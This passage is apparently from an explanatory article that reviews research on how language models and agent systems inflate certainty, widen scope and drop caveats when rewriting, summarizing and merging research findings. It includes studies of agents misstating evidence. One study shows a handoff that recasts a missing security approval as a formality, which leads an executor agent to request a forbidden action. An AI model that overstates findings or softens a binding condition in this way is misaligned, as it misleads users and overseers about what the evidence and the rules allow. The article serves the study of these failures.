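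### Rewriting the rewrite

Belem and colleagues also simulated a chain of rewrites, like the one a finding goes through in an agent system. They had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original sentence.

For scientific findings, increases and decreases in certainty both jumped with the first paraphrase and then levelled off. For X-ray sentences, increases kept accumulating. Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five, and across models the share rose by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first paraphrase and the fifth. Decreases stayed almost flat, below 15% for every model but Llama.

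In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" became "may be present" and then "are present". In another, an opacity that "could represent" early pneumonia became an infiltrate "suggested by" the image and later "evidenced by" it.

The effect is weaker than simple compounding would give. If each paraphrase had made 20% of the still-unchanged sentences firmer and none had ever reverted, 67% would have been firmer after five rounds. Still, the change mostly runs in one direction. X-ray sentences that had become firmer rarely went back, while those that had become weaker were more likely to become firmer later. This is expected if the model is given only the latest version, since a "could" removed in an earlier round is no longer in the text it rewrites. The radiology text also has more qualifications to lose, with about three times as many hedges and similar markers per 100 words as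 the scientific findings.

The chain differed from a real handoff in that it used one model with one instruction and kept each version about as long as the last, whereas an orchestrator shortens, selects and combines text. For an agent system with only two or three rewrites, the first step of these curves matters most, and in both fields much of the harm occurred at that step.

### Human writers as a baseline

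People also raise the certainty of texts they rewrite. Belem and colleagues report that around 30% of human-written scientific findings become inflated in the media, citing Brechman, Lee and Cappella (2009), Sumner and colleagues (2016), and Wuehrl and colleagues (2024). The first study compared press releases about cancer genetics with the newspaper coverage that followed, and the second looked at exaggeration and caveats in press releases and health news.

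That 30% covers only inflation, while the 44 to 75% for models writing news also includes sentences that became weaker, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The nearest equivalent for the models is how often they increased certainty, which ranged from 15 to 50% across the eight models in the second table. Some models therefore did worse than the human figure and some did better. The studies of people also used different definitions and material, and they followed findings from researchers through press offices to journalists who wanted readers.

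For a closer comparison, the same judge also assessed the sentences in SPICED that journalists wrote about each finding. It detected a change of certainty in 23.9% of them, about half the lowest rate for any model in the main experiment. This suggests that the average habits of science journalism don't fully explain the models' changes.

However, the journalists were writing whole articles, perhaps after speaking to the researchers, rather than rewriting isolated sentences as the models were. The selection of pairs may also make the journalists look more careful than they were. The experiment used only findings whose news version earlier annotators had rated as a close match in content, and a news sentence that badly overstated its finding would be less likely to get a high rating. The model rewrites were not filtered this way. A fair test would give people and models the same sentences and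 instructions, which Belem and colleagues leave to future work.

### Newer models, and shifts towards doubt

Some evidence on the successors to the models in these experiments points the other way. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT. They looked for qualifications that the source material did not support and checked what happened to each original claim.

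The results depended on the request. When the prompt asked only for polishing, none of the models added more unsupported qualifications than the originals had, and the six models for which the researchers tracked claims softened 3 to 11% of them. When the prompt asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the claims and retracted another 7.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted almost none. Asking for scientific accuracy without mentioning reviewers affected GPT-6 Astra nearly as strongly. Over three rounds of polishing, the share of claims that GPT-6 Astra had softened stayed between 6 and 8%, so changes did not accumulate as they did in the X-ray chain.

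In another task, the models wrote paragraphs from a sheet of facts and results, much as an orchestrator writes an answer from its subagents' notes. GPT-6 Astra put at least one unsupported qualification into every discussion paragraph, and the other models added far fewer. But two doctoral students used the full papers to check 48 claims that GPT-6 Astra had altered to address reviewers' likely concerns, and both judged the change warranted in 28 cases and unnecessary in 10.

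The experiment shows that the wording of a request can make a recent model express much more doubt. An orchestrator that asks a subagent to check its claims may therefore get quite different prose from one that asks for a summary. The experiment doesn't show that newer models have stopped inflating certainty. The rates that Liao and colleagues report are for claims that the models softened, retracted or dropped, and a model could soften an author's bold claims while still turning a hedged "may" into "does".

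Models also weaken claims that conflict with what they normally accept. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 940 pairs of short documents that were identical except for the central claim, which either agreed or conflicted with what models normally accept. Each document presented its claim as the conclusion of a large study. When models summarized the documents, they nearly always reported the agreeing claims faithfully. Faithfulness was 4 to 32 percentage points lower for the conflicting claims, with the largest drop for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some summaries replaced "confirmed" with "claims" or "alleges", some inserted words such as "debunked", and some reported the opposite of the source with no sign of the change.

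The agreeable documents stated their claims firmly, so near-perfect scores on them don't show whether a model would have kept a hedge. The conflicting claims were mostly false or harmful by design, and a reader might want some of them weakened. But a subagent could also weaken a surprising result that is true, and so pass on to the orchestrator doubt that the source never expressed.

In a user study outside research reporting, heavy use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were meant to answer (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*). The writers chose what to accept from the model, so the increase reflects their decisions as well as the model's tendencies.

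## How often do summaries widen a finding beyond the sample studied?

The rewriting experiments compared how sure two texts sound. A summary can also overstate a finding by applying it to more people, or to a longer period, than the researchers studied.

Peters and Chin-Yee made the main count of such changes, using 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. The 200 abstracts came from eight leading journals, four in general medicine, such as *The Lancet*, and four that cover many sciences, such as *Nature*. The 100 articles all reported clinical studies. Four of the models were in wide use when the study began in January 2024, and the researchers tested six newer ones in March 2025. Newer models have since replaced all ten.

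Two coders classified every source and summary as *generalized* or *restricted*. They counted a text as generalized if at least one of its claims about results was a generic, used the present tense or recommended an action, and as restricted otherwise. A third coder, who did not know where each text came from, repeated the work on 100 texts, and agreement was high (a kappa of 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect). The table paraphrases one example of each shift.

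| Shift | Abstract | Summary |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Specific group to generic | Patients who had a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis had more blood clots within 90 days on aspirin than on enoxaparin, another anti-clotting drug. | The study suggests that enoxaparin prevents clots better than aspirin after a hip or knee replacement. (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Past to present tense | Shedding of the herpes virus HSV-1 was frequent after a first genital infection. | Shedding is common at first after such an infection. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
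| Description to recommendation | The results support the use of the Mediterranean diet in patients who already have cardiovascular disease. | The diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach for such patients. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

The first two shifts overlap, because a generic is in the present tense by definition. They were far more common than the third. GPT-4 Turbo turned specific claims into generics in 25.5% of its summaries of abstracts and past tense into present in 20.5%, but introduced a recommendation in only 2.5%. When simply asked for a summary, all four older models removed recommendations more often than they added them. So the last step of the migraine example, from description to advice, is probably not typical of summaries, though an orchestrator asked what helps with migraines has more reason to give advice.

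### Differences between models

For all models together, the odds of a generalized conclusion were twice as high in a summary as in the abstract it summarized, but the models differed widely. The next table covers the six newer models, which each summarized the 100 medical abstracts after a plain request. Twenty of those abstracts already had a generalized conclusion. "Widened" counts the summaries that generalized where the abstract had not, and "narrowed" counts the reverse. The odds ratios come from a regression that adjusts for the prompt and temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

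| Model | Generalized summaries, of 100 | Widened | Narrowed | Odds ratio against abstracts |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 71 | 2 | 39 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 48 | 3 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 29 | 3 | 3.2 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 26 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 22 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 14 | 3 | 1.3 |

Llama 3.3 widened the conclusion of 71 of the 80 abstracts whose conclusions were restricted. Peters and Chin-Yee's headline finding is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralized in 26 to 73% of cases. These percentages count the generalized summaries minus the 20 abstracts that were already generalized, and they vary with the wording of the prompt.

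Peters and Chin-Yee report no significant difference between the Claude models' summaries and the abstracts. Claude 2 generalized in 19 of its 100 summaries, one fewer than the abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet doubled the number of generalized conclusions from 20 to 40 (p = 0.064), almost the same increase as ChatGPT-4.5 (p = 0.047). Peters and Chin-Yee count ChatGPT-4.5 among the models that overgeneralized and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among those that did not, although neither result meets the stricter threshold of 0.025 given in their methods section for this comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's nonsignificant result means that the data could not rule out chance, so it is not evidence that the model kept to the scope of its sources.

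The rate of widening also depends heavily on the choice of journals. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 already had a generalized conclusion before any model summarized them. Only 20 of those were medical, so the other 88 were among the 100 abstracts from multidisciplinary journals. The four older models summarized both sets, and nearly all of their net widening was in medicine, partly because the multidisciplinary set had so few conclusions left to widen. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, added 14 generalized conclusions in the medical set and none, on balance, in the other. The high rates therefore apply to summaries of carefully limited sources, such as reports of clinical trials, and would be misleading as an estimate for science in general.

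### What the odds ratios mean

Llama 3.3's odds ratio is 39, but its summaries generalized only about four and a half times as often as the abstracts, 89 out of 100 compared with 20 out of 100. The two figures differ because odds are the number of cases in which something happens divided by the number in which it doesn't. The abstracts' odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and Llama 3.3's are 89 to 11, or about 8.1. Dividing 8.1 by 0.25 gives a raw odds ratio of about 32, which the regression's adjustments raise to 39.

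The same caution applies to the study's best-known result. For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had digests that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for clinicians. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the digests (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a news item from the first author's university, Utrecht University, describes this as "nearly five times as likely", which is close to true only when the outcome is rare. If 20% of the digests had generalized, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 55% of the models' summaries did, less than three times the share. If half of the digests had, 83% of the models' summaries would have.

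The comparison covered GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek but no Claude model, so 4.85 isn't an average for chatbots at large. The odds ratios ranged from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo (when tested through its API) to 29 for DeepSeek. The human-written digests are also a narrow sample. They did not generalize significantly more than the articles themselves, but specialists wrote them for other specialists, and Peters and Chin-Yee expect that a university press office would have done worse because it has more reason to attract attention.

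An odds ratio also doesn't measure how far each summary overreached. Changing "was" to "is" counts as much as recommending a drug to patients nobody studied.

### Is a wider claim a mistake?

One of the paper's examples shows why people dispute the coding. An abstract reported that among adults with obesity, weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers and cancer deaths. DeepSeek wrote that the surgery "is associated" with fewer of both in adults with obesity. The coders counted this as an overgeneralization, but many readers would call it accurate because it keeps the population and the cautious word "associated".

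In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a blog post about the study, Grawitch objects to using the abstract's exact scope as the standard for judging summaries. He argues that an abstract is one of the most compressed and guarded parts of a paper, while the discussion section covers what the results might mean beyond the sample. Readers expect a summary to include some of that interpretation. If all of it counts as error, he argues, the study can't separate exaggeration from reasonable inference. Grawitch accepts the counts as solid evidence about fidelity to a text, but he doesn't think they show that models distort the evidence.

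Peters and Chin-Yee partly anticipated this objection, since they accept wider claims when the evidence supports them. They reply that a user who asks only for a summary should get the source's claims with their scope unchanged. According to Utrecht University's account, Peters adds that many of the original texts contained no problematic generalizations and that the models introduced them when summarizing.

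The premise that abstracts are unusually cautious holds for the medical journals in the study but not for the others, where 88% of abstracts already generalized. Peters, Krauss and Braganza (2022) argue in *Generalization bias in science* that scientists extend findings beyond their samples by default, often without noticing. Abstracts may also sound stronger than discussions. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that in some fields one language model usually judged a paper's main result stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. Grawitch could still be right about scope, since a discussion can speculate about all adults even if it hedges every sentence.

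The two sides mostly agree on the facts but disagree about what a summary is for. Its purpose is clearer in an agent system. Suppose one subagent reads a trial in which a drug worked in teenagers over six months, and another reads a trial in which it failed in older adults over two years. If they report that "the drug lowers blood sugar" and "the drug does not lower blood sugar", the orchestrator sees a contradiction that isn't in the studies. If they include the ages and durations, the findings don't conflict. The orchestrator might be right to generalize after comparing several trials, but a subagent that has read only one has little basis for doing so. Keeping to the source's scope therefore seems the better standard for reports between agents, even if a reader of popular science might want something else.

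### How people and models read generics

A generic such as "people benefit from a Mediterranean diet" is ambiguous because it could refer to some people, most or all, so the harm a widened summary does depends on how readers interpret it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees, most of them in those two fields. They also gave the findings to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each. Each finding had bare generic, past-tense and hedged versions (with "might" or "the study suggests"). Participants rated on five-point scales how many people the finding applied to and how credible it was.

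Compared with a generic statement, the past tense lowered perceived breadth by 0.36 points but raised credibility slightly, by 0.05. A hedge lowered perceived breadth by 0.30 and credibility by 0.14. The past tense ("reduced") may therefore be less likely than a hedge ("might reduce") to make a limited claim sound weak.

Psychologists and biomedical researchers read the generics more narrowly than laypeople did, by 0.32 and 0.48 points respectively. The models read them more broadly than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by 0.25 points and DeepSeek by 0.53, and both also rated them considerably more credible. If an orchestrator reads generics this way, a finding could be widened twice, first when the subagent leaves out the sample and again when the orchestrator takes the unqualified sentence to cover nearly everyone. But the experiment collected ratings of isolated sentences, and neither the people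 nor the models had to act on them.

The models' broader readings are sometimes right. One of the 18 findings was that statins reduce the risk of major cardiovascular events, and many studies support it. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing such background evidence. Peters and colleagues did not measure what participants already knew about each topic, and they note that some ratings may reflect how broad a sentence sounds more than a belief that the finding applies so broadly.

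Their results also suggest that writing every finding in the past tense would only partly solve the problem. The specialists read past-tense findings as much narrower than generics, but laypeople read them as only somewhat narrower. Stating the sample ("in 24 adults") leaves less to the reader's interpretation than changing the tense does.

### Systems of 2026

No one appears to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's coding on models released in 2026. Grawitch ran Peters and Chin-Yee's three prompts on their article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The shifts did not reliably appear, but he offers this only as an anecdote.

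The closest recent evidence comes from *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026). The researchers gave research questions to seven systems that search for sources and write reports with citations. They then looked for "smoothed" claims, conclusions that have some support but are stronger or broader than the cited documents warrant as a whole. For each main conclusion in a report, one model searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge model then scored the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, and the researchers treat 3 or more as materially misleading. The table gives the range across four sets of questions for the five commercial systems.

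| System | Claims scored 3 or more (%) |
| :- | -: |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 25–27 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 23–32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93 |

This design meets part of Grawitch's objection because it compares claims with the evidence in the documents rather than the wording of an abstract, so a generic that the cited papers support would pass. The scores are still fairly subjective. Two people also scored 73 of the claims. The judge came within a point of the first person's score on 93% of them, but that person agreed on only 62% of the claims that the judge scored 3 or above. The two people disagreed with each other to a similar extent.

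Singha Roy and colleagues describe three recurring patterns: scope expansion, conclusive wording such as "definitively proves", and the merging of separate results into a conclusion that no source tested. In one example of scope expansion, a report claimed that models based on self-attention, the transformer's core mechanism, need substantially fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting. The cited evidence showed advantages only for some image models in particular comparisons, and some of it suggested the opposite. The paper doesn't report a rate for each pattern, so the share of these claims that are too broad rather than too firm is unknown.

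The Claude models widened findings least in the 2025 study, but in the 2026 study both Claude systems smoothed claims about twice as often as the two GPT systems. Differences in models, tasks and definitions of error could explain this reversal. Still, it is a reason not to rely on Peters and Chin-Yee's advice to use Claude for summaries, which was based on models that are now several generations old.

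*Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (2026) found that GPT and Gemini both tended to call modest treatment effects "practice-changing" when drafting updates to a guideline on a rare lymphoma. Gemini also often presented treatments from early-phase trials as the standard of care, which widens a finding from a few trial participants to everyone with the disease.

### Why scope and certainty need separate tests

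Llama's sentence about enoxaparin widened the finding while adding a hedge. The abstract stated its result without a hedge, for patients with osteoarthritis over 90 days. The summary added "suggests" but dropped both the osteoarthritis and the 90 days. A judge that compares only expressed certainty, like the one Belem and colleagues used, could reasonably call that summary more cautious than its source. Peters and Chin-Yee remark that the broadened claims often still contained words such as "suggests" and "may".

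A model can also keep the sample but omit the uncertainty. The chest X-ray finding concerned one patient, so a summary could overstate only its certainty. A summary of the migraine trial could extend the finding beyond the sample, overstate its certainty, or do both.

| Version of the finding | Scope | Certainty |
| :- | :- | :- |
| In 24 adults over six weeks, the supplement may have reduced migraine days. | Kept | Kept |
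| The supplement may reduce migraine days. | Widened | Kept |
| In 24 adults over six weeks, the supplement reduced migraine days. | Kept | Raised |
| The supplement reduces migraine days. | Widened | Raised |

Peters and Chin-Yee's coding would flag the second and fourth versions, and a test of certainty should flag the third and fourth, so either test alone would miss one of the faulty sentences.

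A broader claim needs a stronger hedge, so a summary that widens a finding can overstate it even if it keeps the original hedge. Suppose the evidence justifies 80% confidence that the supplement works for people like those in the trial and that, if it does, there is a 60% chance that it works for migraine patients generally. Confidence in the broad claim should then be only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, so "probably" suits the narrow claim but is too strong for the broad one.

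The published rates can't be added together to give a total for lost qualifications, because Belem and colleagues scored rewritten sentences and matched claims, while Peters and Chin-Yee scored whole summaries. Nobody seems to have run both tests on the same texts, so how often a model that widens a finding also states it more confidently is still an open question.

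## What happens when reports are relayed and merged?

In the rewriting and summary experiments, a model mostly worked from a single text. An orchestrator can relay a single subagent's report, but it often has several and has to decide how strongly they support an answer together. Merging differs from rewriting in that greater certainty is sometimes correct, because tentative reports that agree can justify a firm conclusion.

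### Uncertainty at the two ends of a relay

Suppose a subagent guesses that a bridge opened in 1931 and reports the date without a hedge. The orchestrator then repeats the date to the user. Software that estimates the orchestrator's uncertainty, for example from the probability it gave to each word, may find very little even though the subagent was unsure, because the orchestrator only had to copy the date from the report.

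*Lost in Communication*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether an orchestrator's uncertainty matches that of the subagent whose reply it relays. The researchers applied four standard uncertainty estimators to both agents, using three open-weight models and tasks that involved recalling facts, estimating magnitudes and using tools. The orchestrator's uncertainty correlated only weakly with the subagent's, even when the researchers held the relayed content fixed. They call this effect "vanishing uncertainty".

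The weak correlation means that someone who monitors only the orchestrator can't reliably tell which of its sentences began as a guess. It doesn't mean that the orchestrator was always the more confident of the two. Nor does it show that orchestrators delete hedges, because these estimators measure a model's confidence in its own output. An orchestrator could copy "probably 1931" word for word and still register as certain of what it wrote.

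*PropUQ-MAS* (2026) proposes calculating uncertainty along the whole chain instead. It treats each agent's output as a node in a graph, with arrows from the earlier outputs that the agent used, and defines a node's uncertainty as its overall probability of error. If the subagent's date is wrong 30% of the time and the orchestrator miscopies 1% of dates, the orchestrator's answer is wrong about 31% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01, assuming a copying error never corrects a wrong date). The method runs while the agents work and needs no repeated executions, but it still depends on a sound initial estimate of the subagent's uncertainty.

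### A caveat that stays in the text and loses its force

An orchestrator can mention a problem and still present it as unimportant. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, using fictional office tasks in which an unmet condition forbids an action. In one task, a company wants to send out a vendor summary before a deadline but lacks the required security approval. A reviewer model with the full record identifies the missing approval. A model then writes a handoff, and an executor model, which sees the handoff but not the full policy, decides what to do.

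In the paper's example, the handoff describes the approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway. A checker that searched the handoff for the word "approval" would find it.

The researchers compared five ways of passing on the reviewer's finding, with 48 cases each. They counted a finding as weakened if the handoff turned the requirement into a caveat, postponed it, or left out something the executor needed to act on it.

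| Handoff | Finding weakened (%) | Forbidden action requested (%) |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Finding passed on directly | 0 | 0 |
| Light summary | 25.0 | 0 |
| Normal handoff | 100 | 54.2 |
| Compressed | 100 | 83.3 |
| Aggressive compression over several steps | 100 | 79.2 |

After a light summary, the finding was weaker in a quarter of the handoffs, but no executor did anything forbidden. Testing only the system's final actions would have shown no difference between that row and the one above it.

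The 100% figure is not an estimate for research reports. The five procedures differed in framing and format as well as in the number of steps, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of shortening. The executor also had instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats. An orchestrator that can open the source and has no such instructions would depend less on the handoff's wording.

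Sun and colleagues then repaired 64 damaged handoffs and ran each through two executor setups. Before the repair, the executors recognized the missing condition as a reason to stop in 6.2% of runs and requested the forbidden action in 85.2%. The repair added a label indicating that the work must stop, the unmet condition, the person or team who can resolve it, and a permitted alternative. After the repair, the executors recognized the condition as a reason to stop in 99.2% of runs and no longer requested the forbidden action.

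The stop label mattered most of the four items. When the researchers left it out, recognition reached only 40.6%, and 7% of runs ended in the forbidden action. When they left out any one of the others, recognition stayed above 90% and no agent requested the forbidden action. In a related test with newly written handoffs, adding only the stop label cut forbidden requests from 81.2% to zero, but adding only the unmet condition left them at 73.4%.

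In the migraine example, "abstract only, full text paywalled" is like the unmet condition, because it describes a gap and leaves the orchestrator to work out what follows. "Do not present this as established until someone has read the full paper" is closer to the stop label. The repair results suggest that the second wording would have more effect. However, the executors had instructions to obey an explicit stop, and an orchestrator writing an answer may have no such instruction.

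### Notes written from earlier notes

In a long job, an agent may inherit a note whose author was also working from a note. Liu (2026) measured the effect of this in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*. He built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules, such as a machine whose lamps show how to set its dials. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds ("lives") and remembered all of them. In the other, eight agents played one life each, and each left its successor a note of at most 300 characters.

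All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight agents, the chain performed about as well as the single agent had after two and a half to four lives. The 300-character limit can't fully explain this, because for every world, a note of that length stated all the rules, and models given that note nearly always succeeded.

To find the cause, Liu let each note-writer read the full record of all earlier lives, while the next player still received only 300 characters. On the ten worlds where each model had lost the most, this recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra, 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. For the two stronger models, most of the loss therefore came from summarizing a summary rather than from the length limit. Replacing one agent with another caused no measurable loss if the new agent received the whole record.

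Writers usually preserved the conclusions in the previous note but rarely added missing ones. With GPT-6.1 Sol, 89% of the rules stated correctly in one note were still correct in the next, while only 14% of the rules missing from one note appeared in the next. Wrong statements were rare, but the next writer repeated 60% of them and corrected 16%.

Liu tracked the rules of invented worlds, not hedges, and most findings in an agent system pass through fewer than eight handoffs, but the mechanism should still apply to qualifications. An agent that finds an odd detail early, such as a trial's unusual dropout rate, may leave it out because it doesn't seem important. If a later agent finds a second oddity that would show why the first matters, it can't compare the two. Subagents that start their own subagents, and agents that repeatedly compact their context, create summaries of summaries.

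### The arithmetic of three reports

Suppose three subagents each investigate whether a company is profitable, and each reports a probability of 0.7. How sure should the orchestrator be?

The calculation is easiest with odds, where a probability of 0.7 is 7 to 3. If the orchestrator started from even odds and the three reports are independent, it can multiply the odds to get (7/3)³ = 343/27, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.93. The reports are independent if, once we know whether the company is profitable, reading one would not help us predict the others.

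If all three subagents relied on the same analyst's study, the orchestrator has received one piece of evidence three times, and the probability is still 0.7.

| Basis of the three reports | Combined odds | Probability |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Three independent studies | 343 to 27 | 0.93 |
| Two reports on one study, the third on another | 49 to 9 | 0.84 |
| One study behind all three | 7 to 3 | 0.70 |

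An orchestrator that merges three reports of "probably profitable" into "almost certainly profitable" is therefore right in the first case but wrong in the last. If it claims 93% certainty when only 70% is justified, it will be wrong about four times as often as that figure implies.

The reports can look identical in all three cases, and the orchestrator can tell the cases apart only if each subagent names its source. A missing source note prevents the user from checking a relayed claim, but it does more harm in a merge, where the orchestrator may also count one study as three.

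When subagents that read the same study agree, it is less likely that one of them misread it, but their agreement can't make up for weaknesses in the study itself. Subagents that read different studies are not fully independent if they run on the same model and tend to make the same mistakes.

Shared background knowledge causes a subtler kind of double counting. Suppose all three subagents knew that 60% of similar companies are profitable, and each included this in its 0.7. Multiplying the three odds would count the background three times. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, use a standard correction that counts it once. If O₀ is the odds from the shared background and O₁, O₂ and O₃ are the odds in the reports, then

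combined odds = O₀ × (O₁/O₀) × (O₂/O₀) × (O₃/O₀).

With background odds of 1.5 to 1, the combined odds are about 5.6 to 1, a probability of 0.85 instead of 0.93. Averaging the three reports would also avoid the double counting, but it gives 0.7 regardless of the evidence behind them, which is too cautious when the studies are independent.

### When a probability is too little

Chu and Shen tested when agents can pool probabilities alone and when they must share the evidence behind them. In one task, three agents each had a private reading from a sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all three could see the same inspection result. The agents reported probabilities, and a program combined them with the corrected formula. For both Qwen models, the program got exactly the right answer for all 32 patterns of readings, so probabilities alone were enough in this task, where the evidence was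 independent and the reports were accurate.

In another example, one agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type the shop delivered. There are two types, equally likely. Whatever type it sees, each agent can only report a 50% chance that the delivery matches the order. Pooling these reports still gives 50%, but if the agents report the connector types instead, it is certain whether they match.

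Chu and Shen measure this loss as I(Y; U | S, P\*), where Y is the answer, U is all the private evidence, S is what everyone knows and P\* is the set of accurately reported probabilities. It is the information about the answer that the private evidence still contains after everyone has reported a probability. The loss is zero for the sensors and one bit, the entire answer, for the connectors.

In an experiment with 60 combinations of orders and products, pooled probabilities gave the right answer 44 times. When a fixed rule forwarded the specifications to a model instead, the model got all 60 right. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so the shortfall came from the format.

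Research tasks can have the same structure. Suppose one subagent learns that a trial tested a 400 mg dose, and another learns that the product on sale contains 100 mg. The orchestrator needs both facts to judge whether the trial supports the product, and neither subagent can express its half of the answer as a probability. Yet a subagent may see a detail such as the dose as only a minor limit on scope.

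A subagent may not know which details matter, and the orchestrator can help by asking. In a lookup task, one agent held a table of 16 or 64 entries and another knew which entry they needed. With a limit of 64 tokens, the pair answered 74 of 100 cases correctly when the first agent had to choose what to send without knowing the query, and all 100 when the second agent asked first. But a compact encoding that fit the whole table within the limit did equally well, so asking helps mainly when the full information won't fit.

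A model can also make mistakes when it has all the information it needs. When the larger Qwen model received a complete table of 1,024 entries, it answered 22 of 25 cases correctly, and it got all 25 when given room for more reasoning. An orchestrator could similarly receive every qualification but fail to use some because it reasons too little about the reports.

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) offers limited evidence from a more realistic setting. Its subagents send messages containing their state (progress, uncertainty and obstacles), a request, and supporting evidence from their tools. The researchers removed one part at a time on GAIA2, a benchmark for agents. Each removal lowered the success rate, and removing the evidence lowered it most. The paper's explanation is that without the tool results, the orchestrator can't judge whether a report is reliable. Each figure averages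 only two runs, and the tasks were not about reporting research.

### Merging medical evidence

The arithmetic works only once someone has turned each source into a number. In practice, a model reads prose about studies of differing quality and has to state what they show together. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, provides a standard for comparison. Its reviewers collect the studies on a question, judge their quality, and write a short conclusion that states how certain the evidence is.

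Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, turned 268 such reviews into questions and gave them to eight AI systems. They chose reviews published after the models' training data ended. The systems could search the web, but in the stricter version, software hid the Cochrane review so the systems couldn't copy its conclusion. A language model then broke each answer into single facts and compared them with the review.

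Depending on the system, 44.8 to 84.0% of the conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. The conclusions also left out 55.4 to 84.7% of the facts in the reviewers' own conclusions. Common errors included reversing the effect of a treatment, misdescribing the quality of the evidence, and drawing broad conclusions that didn't distinguish between outcomes. For example, a broad conclusion might call a treatment effective when it reduces pain but doesn't improve survival.

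The researchers also read 20 agent logs. In 18 of them, the agent made errors in combining the evidence, such as overstating the certainty of "very uncertain" evidence or inventing effect sizes. Only 6 had errors in finding or choosing sources. Across the 20 logs, the agents had usually found usable material but misstated what it showed.

The headline range depends partly on answer length, because a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. If each fact had a 5% chance of contradicting the review, 64% of answers with 20 facts would contain at least one contradiction. The range also includes reversed effects and other plain mistakes, so it isn't a rate of lost qualifications. What counts as a contradiction is also partly a matter of judgment. Two doctors who labelled a sample of facts as supported, contradicted or neither agreed on 69% of them, and the model that did the scoring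 agreed with each doctor about as often.

Part of the problem may also have arisen before the reports were merged. When an agent opened a web page through the researchers' software, a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, first summarized the page. An agent that overstated a study could have been working from a summary that had already dropped the caveat. Jung and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

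The problem persisted even with access to the finished review. The researchers put the same questions to three public services without hiding anything and found at least one contradiction in 56.3% of answers from Google's AI Overview, 59% from Google's AI Mode, and 50.8% from OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians.

Newer models do better. The researchers combine accuracy and coverage in a score from 0 to 1. In the strict test, the best system in the main experiment, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337, and the more recent GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411. The reviewers' own conclusions, which the researchers submitted as a check, scored 0.95, so high scores are possible on this scale.

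### Accuracy by type of statement

Kosmos, a research system from Edison Scientific, lets us compare merged claims with the simpler claims around them. A run starts about 200 agents, some to analyse data and others to search the literature. Software adds summaries of their results to a shared store, called a world model, which Kosmos later uses to write its reports. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes how scientists checked 102 statements from three of these reports by redoing the analysis or searching the literature themselves, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited.

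| Type of statement | Accurate (%) |
| :- | -: |
| From data analysis | 85.5 |
| From the literature | 82.1 |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9 |
| All | 79.4 |

The drop in accuracy for synthesis statements fits the idea that many of the problems start when reports are merged, but the sample is small. The percentages imply that 11 of 19 synthesis statements were accurate, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 77%. Statements that interpret evidence are also harder for both people and models to get right, so the gap doesn't show that the summaries in the shared store caused the errors.

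Even in one of its successes, Kosmos drew a stronger conclusion than its data supported, though the measurements themselves were fine. It analysed chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice and correctly found that certain molecules had increased. It then ruled out the possibility that the brain was making these molecules from scratch and concluded that it was probably recycling them. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data were snapshots of chemical levels, and that only measurements over time could have settled the question.

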